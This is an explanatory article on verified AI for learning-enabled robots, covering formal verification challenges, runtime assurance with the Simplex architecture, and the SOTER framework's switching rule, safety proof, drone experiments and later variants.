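# Verified intelligent autonomous systems: the goal of provable safety for robots that learn

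## What the goal asks for

A verified intelligent autonomous system is a robot or vehicle that uses machine learning and has strong, ideally provable, assurance that it meets a mathematically stated requirement, such as that a drone never touches a building or that a car keeps a minimum distance from everything around it. The goal comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies systems mathematically and checks them by proof. Chip designers use its tools routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. Chips and conventional programs follow rules that somebody wrote, but a learned component, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from training data. Nobody can predict what it will do with a new image by reading its millions of parameters.

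*SOTER* (2018), by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, presents a programming framework for safe robot software and appeared at a conference in 2019. It ends with the hope that extensions to teams of robots, requirements that involve probability, and surroundings with moving obstacles will bring progress "towards the goal of verified intelligent autonomous systems". For the goal, it cites *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry. Sanjit Seshia also worked on *SOTER*. The position paper uses the term "Verified AI" and covers more than robots, although problems with autonomous and semi-autonomous vehicles largely shaped it.

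In 2016, Seshia and colleagues defined the goal in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* as systems that are "provably correct with respect to mathematically-specified requirements". Their 2020 revision changed this to systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness". The requirements are still mathematical, but proof is now an ideal rather than a condition. If a car's makers searched millions of simulated journeys for a violation and found none, the car would not meet the 2016 definition, but the search would count towards meeting the 2020 one.

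The change also removed a mismatch, because the 2016 paper already included simulation-based search among its verification techniques, and such a search cannot deliver the proof that the definition demanded. But the definition lost its clear threshold. "Strong" has none, so the label "verified" no longer means that something has been proved. Readers have to check for each system which property was proved, in which model and on what assumptions.

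### The verification question

A verification problem has three inputs. S is a model of the system. E is the environment model, a mathematical description of everything outside the system that can affect it. The specification φ is a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. In slides from 2021, Seshia writes the question as "Does S || E satisfy φ?", where the two bars mean that the system and environment run together. Engineers call this a closed loop, in which the controller, the machine and its surroundings affect one another. The verifier, a computer program, returns either yes, in some tools with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample. A counterexample is a run of the model that breaks φ, and it shows engineers step by step how the failure happens.

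For a cart that drives towards a wall in a warehouse, S contains the cart's control program and its laws of motion, E contains the wall and the floor, and φ is the requirement that the distance d to the wall never falls to zero. If the brakes reduce the cart's speed by at least b metres per second every second, the cart needs at most v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. For v = 2 and b = 1, this is 2 metres. A cart moving at that speed 1 metre from the wall has not yet violated φ, but no control program can guarantee that it will stop in time. The safe set, the set of states in which the system must remain, therefore has to take into account speed as well as position. Here it consists of all pairs of d and v for which d is greater than v²/(2b).

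One way to prove φ is to compute the reachable set, all the states the system could enter within a given time from a given start, and show that it stays within the safe set. The proof is reliable only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports that φ holds for a model that can break φ. The model also has to be right, so engineers usually make it over-approximate, which means that it allows everything the real machine and its surroundings can do, and perhaps more. For example, the cart's model might allow any braking strength from b upwards, although the real brakes never exceed 3b. If a sound verifier proves φ for an over-approximate model, φ also holds for the real cart, because the proof covers everything the cart can do. A counterexample is less reliable because it may be a false alarm, describing something that could never happen.

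No algorithm can answer every such question. Many robots are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, such as a drone's switch from cruising to landing. Even when a hybrid system's equations are linear, whether it can ever reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no program answers correctly for all inputs. Seshia and colleagues concluded in 2016 that engineers must either find realistic classes of problem that are tractable or accept methods that are incomplete, and may return no answer, or unsound, and may return a wrong one.

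Formal verification, in the strict sense, means a mathematical proof or an exhaustive computation over a model. Falsification, a weaker but less demanding method, is a guided search, usually in simulation, for behaviour that violates φ. According to Desai and colleagues, tools that compute reachable sets need an explicit description of the robot's dynamics, often fail to scale when the system has many discrete states, and analyse a model that may differ from the software on board. They add that falsification avoids this mismatch by running the actual software against a detailed simulator, but the simulations take a long time, and a search that finds no violation does not prove that the system satisfies φ.

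### Five challenges

For a robot that learns, each of the three inputs is hard to write down, and the computation is hard even once they exist. Seshia and colleagues grouped these difficulties into five challenges, with a principle for each. The last two challenges in the 2016 list were generating training data and making verification engines scale. The second version, from October 2017, merged those two into one challenge about computation and added another, how to design systems that are correct from the start. The 2020 revision keeps that list.

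Environment modelling comes first because everything else depends on it. When engineers verify a device driver, they know the interface through which its environment can act on it. A car in rush-hour traffic has no such interface, and its designers cannot list in advance which people and vehicles will matter, let alone how each will behave. If they allowed every other vehicle to do anything physically possible, some vehicle could always swerve into the car's path, and the verifier would keep reporting collisions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* proposes modelling the environment with data, probabilities and introspection. Where engineers can estimate a probability, they include it in the model along with its uncertainty. Where they cannot, they model only which behaviours are possible. They can build models of human drivers from experiments in driving simulators. In introspection,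 an algorithm starts from the system and works out what must be true of its environment for φ to hold.

Writing the specification is the next difficulty. A farm robot must stop for people, but nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, so nobody can write a φ for the network that detects people in the robot's camera images. Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers instead specify the behaviour of the whole closed loop, requiring that the moving robot never come within two metres of a person. A program can check this in a simulator, because the simulator holds the position of every simulated person. The engineers then derive constraints on the detector from this requirement. For instance, the detector may miss somebody at the far end of the field but must report anybody within braking range.

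Formal specifications and machine learning also differ in form in two ways. First, classical specifications are either true or false, whereas machine learning works with scores and rewards. Some logics, such as signal temporal logic, provide both a verdict and a number for the margin by which the robot's run met the specification, such as 0.3 metres. Second, training data is sometimes the only existing statement of what people want. For these cases, the authors propose specification mining, in which an algorithm infers a formal specification from recorded behaviour or demonstrations. The inferred specification can help analyse a component even if it is inexact or unreadable.

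The learned component is also hard to verify because its inputs and the network itself are so large. A drone that finds its landing pad by camera may receive images of 1,000 by 600 pixels in three colours, or 1.8 million numbers per image. The networks that the Berkeley group used in its driving examples have up to 60 million parameters. One proposal is abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler model that a verifier can handle. Another is to have the network produce explanations of its outputs in a form that verification tools can use. A third proposal is to search a semantic feature space. The tool varies features such as the time of day, the cloud cover or the position of the pad instead of individual pixels, and a renderer turns each combination into an image. This reduces the search from millions of dimensions to a few and finds failures that engineers can interpret, but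 the result depends on how closely the rendered images resemble those from the real camera. A component that keeps learning in service raises a separate problem, because a proof about the network may not hold after the network changes.

The fourth challenge, scalable computation, requires breaking the problem into parts. Suppose a warehouse robot has a route planner and a steering controller. The planner guarantees routes that stay at least half a metre from every shelf, provided the map is correct. The controller guarantees that the robot strays no more than 0.3 metres from its route, provided the floor is dry. Each guarantee can be proved without knowing how the other program works, and together they show that the robot never touches a shelf if both conditions hold. Computer scientists call a condition paired with a guarantee an assume-guarantee contract. A theory of these contracts exists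 for ordinary software and hardware, but in 2020 Seshia and colleagues wrote that there was none yet for AI-based systems, partly because a perception component has no specification to put into a contract.

The rest of their fourth principle is to make formal methods quantitative and randomised. A quantitative tool returns a number, such as the probability of a collision, where a classical verifier returns yes or no. Randomised tools generate training and test data under three kinds of constraint. For images of the warehouse, a hard constraint would forbid boxes that overlap in space, a soft constraint would keep the scenes similar to real ones, and a randomness requirement would stop the generator from repeating the same few scenes.

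Correct-by-construction design, which the paper calls "perhaps the toughest challenge of all", would make a separate verification step unnecessary. Solving it fully requires solving the other four challenges. A partial approach pairs the learner with an oracle. For example, a walking robot might learn its gait in simulation while a falsifier looks for terrain on which it falls. Each fall is added to the training data, and learning resumes. The loop ends when the falsifier finds no more falls, which is weaker evidence than the proof a verifier could provide if it were the oracle. In safe learning, engineers compute a safety envelope beforehand and let the learning algorithm tune the controller only within it. The last element of the principle is runtime assurance, and BerkeleyLearnVerify, the Berkeley group's project site, lists SOTER under this heading.

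### Proof before deployment and protection during operation

Formal verification is done before deployment, and if a learned component steers the robot, the proof has to deal with that component. Runtime assurance avoids this by monitoring the system while it operates and overriding an untrusted part before it can break φ. Most designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. An advanced controller, often a learned one, drives the robot well but has not been proved safe. A safe controller is simpler and usually slower, but has been proved to keep the system safe. A trusted monitor, called the decision module, switches between the two.

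Suppose a neural network now drives the warehouse cart. Every tenth of a second, the decision module reads the cart's speed and its distance to the wall. At worst, the network will accelerate as hard as it can until the next reading. If the motor adds at most 1 metre per second every second, a cart at 2 metres per second will reach 2.1 and cover about 0.2 metres in that time. The brakes then need about 2.2 metres to stop it. So if the wall is more than about 2.4 metres away, the network may keep control for another tenth of a second. Otherwise the safe controller brakes. This calculation covers every command the network could send, so it doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

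The proof now has to show that the safe controller stops the cart and that the decision module switches to it in time. The figures for motor, brakes and measurement error also have to hold for the actual cart. This is easier than proving the network safe, because people wrote the controller and the decision module, and they can measure the brakes. A safety filter serves the same purpose less abruptly, by changing the proposed action as little as possible to keep the system in its safe set. Here it would cap the network's speed command at the highest speed from which the brakes can still stop the cart in time.

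This arrangement protects better against bad control than against bad perception. If a neural network estimates the distance to the wall from camera images, the decision module inherits any errors in that estimate, even if its own arithmetic is correct. Desai and colleagues assume that the software which estimates the robot's position and speed is trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. The scheme also needs a fallback that is always available. A cart can stop where it stands, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Runtime assurance still depends on formal verification of the safe controller and the decision module, but engineers don't have to verify the component they understand least.

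### Assumptions that the robot can check

Every guarantee about the cart has had the form "if A holds, then φ holds", where A is an assumption, such as that the brakes work at a certain strength. Seshia and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the robot should monitor A while it operates. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. The car also tracks traffic lights, the number and speed of nearby vehicles, and an estimate of what each human driver intends. The designers' tools would have to use all this information to derive a condition that the car can check and that is sufficient for φ.

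Ideally A is the weakest sufficient assumption, because the guarantee then covers more situations. "The floor grips well enough to brake at strength b" is weaker than "the floor is dry", if every dry floor grips well enough and some wet ones do too. But a moisture sensor can test for dryness at any time, while the cart can measure grip only by braking. The paper acknowledges that one may have to accept a stronger assumption to get one that the robot can monitor efficiently and a human operator can understand.

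In the 2016 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, the robot was to monitor the assumptions "so as to ensure that they always hold". A monitor cannot make an assumption hold, such as the assumption that the floor is dry, and the 2020 revision gives it the more modest purpose of letting the robot take mitigating action when an assumption fails. φ may well still hold at that point, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The warning has to come early enough for the robot to slow down before the wet patch, and engineers then need a further argument that slowing down is safe. The paper reported that tools could extract monitorable assumptions only in "very simple cases", and that turning such assumptions into monitors and devising the mitigating actions remained largely unsolved.

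Industry uses a coarser kind of assumption called the operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic under which a system is meant to work. Developers write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use within those conditions. A proof that A implies φ can be one piece of that evidence, but the reasons to believe A have to come from elsewhere, typically from tests and measurements.

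"Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" argues that research is unlikely ever to remove the condition, and its 2020 version is firmer about this than its 2017 version. The 2017 version questions whether anyone can build AI-based systems that are correct by construction "in many scenarios", such as autonomous driving. The 2020 version drops that limit and extends the doubt to formal verification, unless engineers make restrictive assumptions. Even if every challenge of specification and verification were solved, the paper expects that "one will not be able to prove unconditional safe and correct operation", because of undecidability and the difficulty of modelling the environment. Environment modelling looks harder to overcome. Better algorithms can enlarge the class of problems that a verifier can handle, but no calculation can show that a model of a street contains everything that will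 happen there.

### Continual assurance

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, reached a similar position from a procurement perspective. Its *Assured Autonomy* research programme is based on the observation that existing safety standards mainly cover systems with a human in the loop and were written on the assumption that a system stops learning once it is in service. The programme aims for "continual assurance", in which developers provisionally assure safety and correct function at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate that assurance during operation as the system and its environment change. It prioritised military autonomous vehicles as test problems and was to produce publicly available tools for commercial and defence use.

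Continual assurance overlaps with the monitored assumptions of Verified AI, but it must also cover changes in the system itself. If a proof shows that φ holds whenever A holds, the proof can stay the same while the robot monitors A. But DARPA's definition of a learning-enabled component includes knowledge that the component acquires while it operates, so S changes, and the proof may no longer apply even when the surroundings behave as assumed. Seshia and colleagues list this as an open problem, because either the original verification must allow for future changes in the component or verification must continue as the component changes. Runtime assurance partly avoids the problem, since the decision module's calculation does not depend on what the network has learned. The agreement between the two programmes is weak evidence that either is right, because Assured Autonomy helped fund both SOTER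 and the 2020 revision.

The need for safe operation in control and robotics also prompted a later programme of the US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a February 2025 workshop for the programme's researchers, describes this origin and notes that safety matters as much for chatbots or medical advice, but is less well defined there and depends on context. Robots have an advantage here because a requirement such as a minimum distance can be written down as φ.

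### What the authors have said of progress

The Berkeley group's site organizes its results by challenge and offers two open-source tools. Scenic is a language in which engineers describe traffic scenes or flight conditions as probability distributions, and VerifAI searches such scenes for violations of a specification. BerkeleyLearnVerify documents two case studies with industrial partners, one on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft and one on testing autonomous vehicles first in simulation and then on a real track. Both case studies involve analysis and testing rather than a proof for a complete vehicle.

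The position paper reached a wider readership in July 2022 as an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Seshia discusses the article in CACM's video *Toward Verified AI*. It kept the five challenges, now with three principles each. By then, methods for learning within a safe envelope had advanced a good deal, but nobody had achieved provably safe deep reinforcement learning from raw sensor data to motor commands. Runtime assurance either worked only for particular classes of system or required engineers to design the monitors and fallbacks by hand.

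A year later, in *Design Automation for Verified AI Based Autonomy*, Seshia (2023) wrote of "initial progress" and said that limits in safety, reliability, security and robustness were holding back wider deployment. The abstract for an April 2025 lecture in Stockholm, *Towards a Design Flow for Verified AI-Based Autonomy*, no longer included the word "initial", but Seshia made much the same request for a new generation of design automation tools that would make developing high-assurance autonomy routine, as such tools have long done for chips.

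Another 2025 lecture, Seshia's *Full-Stack AI-Enabled Formal Methods*, describes the reverse relation between the two fields, the use of machine learning inside verification tools. One use is creating formal models from descriptions in ordinary language. This could reduce the effort of writing S, E and φ, which has held the field back from the start. Someone would still need to check that the formal model means what the description meant, because a sound verifier can correctly prove a property that is not the intended one.

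Roboticists outside the Berkeley group still treat the matter as open. *AI and the verification of autonomous systems* (2026), the plan for a workshop at a large robotics conference in Pittsburgh in autumn 2026, lists open problems and real deployment failures for discussion. One aim of the workshop is to identify situations where autonomy without AI may remain preferable because it is easier to verify.

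## A surveillance drone with a proved backup controller

The usual reference for the Simplex architecture is Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The architecture applies well beyond robots, and Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a program that sorts a list.

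Suppose programmers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program overruns a timer, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however the fast program works. Sha points out that a person could take the fast program's place.

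Robots need a different check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct. A Simplex monitor checks only whether the backup controller could still keep the system stable after the command, and if so, allows it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight-control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

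### SOTER's module and its switching rule

Desai and colleagues applied this design in SOTER to a drone that patrols a city by flying repeatedly to a series of surveillance points. A motion planner computes a path of waypoints, and a lower-level controller steers the drone from each waypoint to the next. With the controller from PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the drone overshot at high speed and hit obstacles as it flew between four points. Another controller, built from data, usually followed a figure of eight closely but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it. Both controllers flew well most of the time, so the group looked for a way to keep them.

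A SOTER module consists of an advanced controller, a safe controller, a decision module, a period Δ, a safe set G and a stricter inner set H. The decision module reads the system's state every Δ. In the paper's sample code, the advanced controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the safe controller every 60 and the decision module every 150.

The switching rule depends on a worst-case reachable set. Write Reach(x, any, t) for all the states that the system could enter within time t from state x if the controller sent any commands it is able to send. At each reading, the decision module does one of three things:

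- If the safe controller is in charge and x is in H, it gives control to the advanced controller.
- If the advanced controller is in charge and Reach(x, any, 2Δ) is not wholly inside G, it gives control to the safe controller.
- Otherwise it changes nothing.

The rule covers the next 2Δ because two delays can add up. Up to Δ can pass between one reading and the next, and after a switch, up to another Δ can pass before the safe controller first runs. The calculation for the warehouse cart in the previous section covered only one period because it assumed that the brakes would act at once.

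Earlier Simplex designs mostly switched in one direction, from the advanced controller to the safe one. The inner set H adds a safe way to switch back. Without it, a single switch to the safe controller would leave the drone with that slow controller for the rest of the mission.

### Why the system never leaves the safe set

Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets these conditions:

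- P1: The decision module runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often. The two controllers publish the same outputs, so that either can replace the other.
- P2a: From any state in G, the safe controller keeps the system in G for ever.
- P2b: From any state in G, the safe controller eventually brings the system into H and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- P3: From any state in H, no commands can take the system out of G within 2Δ.

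The safety theorem is about an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true. The invariant requires the current state to be in G while the safe controller is in charge, and all of Reach(x, any, Δ) to be in G while the advanced controller is in charge. In both modes the current state is in G, so the system never leaves the safe set as long as the invariant holds. Every module starts with its safe controller in charge, so the system only has to start in G.

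The proof of the theorem shows that the invariant holds from any reading the decision module takes, at time T, until the next reading. There are four cases.

If the safe controller is in charge and keeps control, the state is in G by the invariant, and P2a keeps it there.

If the safe controller hands over to the advanced controller, the rule requires the state to be in H. By P3, no commands can then take the system out of G before T + 2Δ. At any moment up to T + Δ, at least Δ of this guaranteed time remains, as the invariant requires. By P1, the decision module will have taken another reading by T + Δ.

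If the advanced controller stays in control, the decision module has just found that Reach(x, any, 2Δ) lies inside G. The system is again guaranteed to stay in G for 2Δ, and the next reading comes within Δ.

If the advanced controller loses control at T, it must have either passed the test at the previous reading or taken control then with the system in H. Either way, no commands could take the system out of G within 2Δ of that reading, and Δ of that time remains at T. By P1, the safe controller runs at least once in the remaining time, and by P2a the system stays in G from then on, which completes the proof.

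P2b plays no part in the argument. It ensures that the advanced controller gets control back, which matters for performance but not for safety.

Like the calculation for the warehouse cart, the proof covers every command that the advanced controller could send, so it does not depend on how that controller works. It still applies if developers retrain the controller, replace it or introduce a bug. They only need to know the set of possible outputs, such as the greatest acceleration that the controller can command. Desai and colleagues note that calculating with the controller's actual behaviour could give a less cautious rule, but the controller would then no longer be a black box.

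### A robot that drives towards a wall

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 3 metres per second and can accelerate or brake at up to 4 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance from speed v, by the formula used for the warehouse cart, is v²/8 metres, or 1.125 metres at 3 metres per second. The safe set G again contains the states in which the wall is further away than the robot's stopping distance, and the safe controller brakes as hard as it can.

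With Δ at 0.15 seconds, the decision module has to allow for 0.3 seconds of full acceleration. In that time the robot would cover 1.08 metres and reach 4.2 metres per second. It would then need another 2.205 metres to stop, so the decision module switches when the wall is 3.285 metres away or less. Halving Δ reduces this distance to 2.115 metres.

| Δ | Distance covered in 2Δ | Speed after 2Δ | Stopping distance from that speed | Switching distance |
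|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 1.08 m | 4.2 m/s | 2.205 m | 3.285 m |
| 0.075 s | 0.495 m | 3.6 m/s | 1.62 m | 2.115 m |

For a robot that can accelerate and brake at the same rate a, the switching distance is v²/(2a) + 4vΔ + 4aΔ². The first term is the braking distance. The other two allow for the time between checks, and here they add 2.16 metres for the longer period and 0.99 metres for the shorter.

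The margin is just large enough for the worst case. Suppose that at one reading the wall is slightly more than 3.285 metres away, so the advanced controller keeps control, and that it then accelerates as hard as it can. At the next reading the robot is 2.79 metres from the wall and moving at 3.6 metres per second, and the decision module switches to the safe controller. If the safe controller takes another 0.15 seconds to start, the distance falls to 2.205 metres and the speed rises to 4.2 metres per second. The robot then stops just short of the wall.

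The safe set G must account for speed here too, even though the decision module looks 0.3 seconds ahead. Suppose the engineers had defined G by position alone, as all states in which the robot is not touching the wall. The decision module would then switch to the safe controller only when the wall was 1.08 metres away, which is how far the robot could travel in 0.3 seconds. At 3 metres per second the robot needs 1.125 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall even if it braked immediately. This G violates P2a because it contains states from which the safe controller cannot avoid a collision.

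Looking further ahead doesn't solve this in general. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with three states. The untrusted controller moves the system from its initial state to a second state that is still safe, but from which every choice leads to the unsafe third state. A monitor that looks one step ahead allows the move. A longer look-ahead would catch it, but would fail in turn if enough safe states that lead inevitably to the unsafe one were added. The monitor should instead check that the system stays in a recoverable set, meaning safe states from which the safe controller can keep the system safe forever. P2a requires SOTER's safe set to be recoverable in this sense.

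H has to satisfy P3, and the largest set that does so contains exactly the states in which the advanced controller would pass the 2Δ test. With Δ at 0.15 seconds, a robot at rest must be more than 0.36 metres from the wall to be in this set. A safe controller that only brakes may stop the robot 0.2 metres from the wall and leave it there for ever. This is safe but violates P2b, so the safe controller also has to back the robot away from the wall after stopping.

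In SOTER, the programmer chooses Δ and H. A large Δ moves the switching boundary away from obstacles, so the slow controller flies the drone through more of the city. A small Δ with a large H keeps the advanced controller in charge longer, but control may pass back and forth more often because the two boundaries are close together. Desai and colleagues listed finding the best values automatically as future work.

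### Three protected parts

SOTER divides the drone's safety requirement into three parts and gives each its own module. The planner must never produce a path that crosses an obstacle, the motion controller must follow the path closely enough to avoid collisions, and the drone must never crash because its battery is low. The first two together rule out collisions. A single module around all of the drone's software would instead need one safe controller and one switching rule for everything.

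The composition theorem lets engineers prove the modules separately. If every module is well-formed, no two share a controller or a decision module, and no two publish the same output, then all their invariants hold together. The modules may read the same inputs. The proof is short because each module's proof already covers arbitrary behaviour by everything outside the module. Connecting another module restricts that behaviour, so it can only remove possible runs of the system.

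The drawback is that a module's switching rule cannot rely on assumptions about its neighbours. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) instead derives each component's switching rule from assumptions about its environment, using the assume-guarantee contracts described in the previous section. Stronger assumptions may let the advanced controller act more often, but other components then have to meet them.

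For the motion module, the group used a tool called FaSTrack to generate a safe controller with the required properties. Another tool computed the states from which the drone could hit an obstacle within 2Δ. For the planner, they took a standard algorithm from a public library and inserted bugs so that some of its paths ran through obstacles. The module had to stop those paths from reaching the drone.

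The arithmetic is simpler for the battery module, whose safe controller lands the drone. The decision module takes the current charge, subtracts the most that any commands could use within 2Δ, and switches to the safe controller if the result is less than the charge needed to land from the drone's greatest height. It returns control only when the battery is above 85%. Because charge changes more slowly than position, this module has a larger Δ than the motion module.

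Desai and colleagues define the battery module's safe set as all states with some charge left. Read literally, this definition violates P2a, since a drone high above the ground with 1% charge is in the set but may be unable to land in time. The switching test avoids the problem by keeping enough charge in reserve. A definition that fits the theorem would include only states with enough charge to land, just as the wall robot's safe set includes only states with enough room to stop.

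### Flights, simulations and 34 crashes

The group tested the motion module on a course past four points. With the unsafe controller alone, the drone took 10 seconds on average and could collide with obstacles. With the module it took 14 seconds, and with the safe controller alone it took 24. The module's protection therefore added 4 seconds, compared with 14 for flying the whole course on the safe controller.

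In a longer test, the drone flew to random surveillance points in a detailed simulator for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. The advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. Safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the decision module had switched, but the operating system did not run the safe controller in time for the drone to recover. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because P1 requires the safe controller to run at least once every Δ. That assumption failed in these runs, so the last case of the proof did not hold. The group had used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which can delay a program when the computer is busy. They believe a real-time operating system, which is designed to meet deadlines, would prevent such crashes,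 but they left that test for future work.

If the wall robot's safe controller starts a tenth of a second later than the proof allows, the robot is 1.765 metres from the wall at 4.6 metres per second. It needs 2.645 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.7 metres per second. In 2008, Sha listed timeliness among the properties that engineers must verify in such an architecture, along with protection, which means that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component. A proof about the two controllers establishes neither property unless someone also verifies the software and hardware that run them.

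The definition of an intervention suggests that the 34 crashes were separate from the 109 successful interventions. If so, roughly one emergency in four ended in a crash. Desai and colleagues do not report an equally long run without the modules, so the test doesn't show how many crashes the modules prevented.

### What the guarantee assumes and leaves open

The case study was simpler than a real city because the obstacles did not move, the software knew their positions in advance, and there was no wind. The guarantee also depends on the trusted estimates of position and speed mentioned in the previous section. The group considered methods for checking P2 and P3 outside the scope of their paper. In the language, the programmer supplies the functions that test for H and whether the system could leave G within 2Δ. An error in either function could undermine the guarantee even if the theorem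 is correct.

Monitors can check some of these assumptions in flight. In *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, Desai, Qadeer and Seshia describe a related framework, Drona, which tests a drone's high-level software using simplified models of the drone's surroundings and low-level controllers. During flight, monitors check that the real components behave as the models allow and trigger a recovery procedure if a component does not. Drona tests the high-level software rather than proving it correct, but testing one component at a time uncovered several critical bugs.

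Desai and colleagues also left open the problem of coordinated switching, which would be needed when one module's switch to its safe controller requires another module to switch too.

### Several robots and manual priorities

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) moved the framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for robots, and took up two of these extensions. In simulation, two wheeled robots drove to random points on a grid with fixed obstacles. Each robot had monitors for collisions, leaving the grid and low battery, and each monitor had its own safe controller. If both robots were heading for the same point, one waited until the other had arrived.

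Several monitors can raise an alarm at once, and their safe controllers may then conflict. For example, a robot with a low battery should drive to its charger, but the collision monitor may require it to wait. Shivakumar and colleagues settled such conflicts with a fixed order of priority, with collisions first, then the grid boundary, then the battery. They described combining the decisions as "still a manual step" and planned to develop a systematic method.

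The monitors in these examples also measure Δ in waypoints rather than time. The decision module checks whether any of the next Δ waypoints lies in a dangerous place. Raising Δ from 1 to 2 kept a simulated drone further from the walls. But the safety theorem requires checking everywhere the robot could go under the worst commands, not only where it plans to go. The original guarantee therefore does not carry over to these examples without a further argument that the robot stays close to its plan.

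### Controllers that learn from their mistakes

SOTER protects a drone from a poor controller but doesn't improve the controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added online retraining. When a neural network proposes a command that would leave the backup unable to guarantee safety, the backup takes over and the system adds the command to the training data with a large penalty. While the backup is in control, a learning algorithm updates the network, which keeps proposing commands that the machine doesn't carry out.

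They tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve fixed obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 journeys, which led to about 71,000 updates of the network. They then ran the old and new networks without the backup from the same 1,000 starting points. The original network proposed an unrecoverable command on 100 of these journeys and the retrained one on 8, while the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped less. The improvement from retraining was uneven, and after 20,000 updates the average score, which reflects both safety and speed, was slightly worse than at the start.

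A controller that performs well with a backup may have learned little about avoiding unsafe commands, as an experiment with an inverted pendulum showed. In one version, the backup replaced any unrecoverable command the network produced, and the network learned from the replacement. When the group later tested these networks without the backup, they produced unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 trials. Networks that had been penalized for their own bad commands did so in none.

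Phan and colleagues also changed the rule for switching back. SOTER returns control only if no command could lead to an unsafe state within 2Δ. They consider this more conservative than necessary because it doesn't account for how the advanced controller behaves. One of their rules simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control if the simulation doesn't trigger another switch. Safety does not depend on this prediction, because the decision module keeps checking every command after the handover.

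A later design, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), also retrains the learned controller, but preferably on the backup's actual commands, because this requires no simulation and less computation. Phan and colleagues had avoided training on such commands, partly because a network that imitates a cautious backup may perform worse. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) combines a learned path-tracking controller with a traditional fallback and sets out design considerations for stability as well as safety.

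### A backup that nobody has proved

For many machines, the hardest step is finding a safe controller and proving P2a. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed this step in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software.) In their design, the advanced controller proposes one command and the backup extends it into a list. For a car, the list might continue with steering to the side of the road and stopping. The decision module checks whether the system would stay safe if it carried out the whole list and then repeated the last command forever. If so, the module stores the list and carries out the first command. If the list fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the list it stored earlier.

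The safety proof takes only a few lines. The system starts with a list of commands that is safe for ever. After it carries out the first command, the rest of the list is also safe for ever, and the decision module replaces a list only with another that has passed the same check. The system therefore always has a safe list stored, even if both controllers produce nonsense. The proof still requires a correct decision module and an accurate model of the machine. It also doesn't guarantee that the system is useful, since a decision module that rejected every new list would still be safe. A second theorem shows that the advanced controller always stays in control if it sends only recoverable commands and both the backup and the decision module are as good as possible.

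Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that all flew towards the centre of a circle. Their backup was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Analysis of that system had mostly covered encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft, without being programmed to, flew in something like a roundabout.

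These results hold for a simulation in which the decision module had an exact model of the aircraft. When the group added sensor errors or disturbances to a simpler example with seven robots, the decision module had to compute reachable sets instead of single paths, which took about 2 milliseconds. They did not report this for the fifteen aircraft, whose model has 240 variables. Speed could also be a limit, because their laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen in turn, it could predict only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions.

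A late check is less dangerous in this design than a late safe controller is in SOTER. In SOTER's crashes, the decision module ran but the safe controller did not. With a stored list, the next safe command would already have been available. Fewer programs would have to meet a deadline, though the software that sends the stored commands would still have to run on time.

### Learning when to switch

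Miller and colleagues class SOTER as safe but not optimal, because never letting the system leave the recoverable set can reduce performance by forbidding harmless moves. The untrusted controller might briefly enter a state from which the backup could not recover and then leave it without trouble. SOTER forbids this because it has no information about what the controller will do next.

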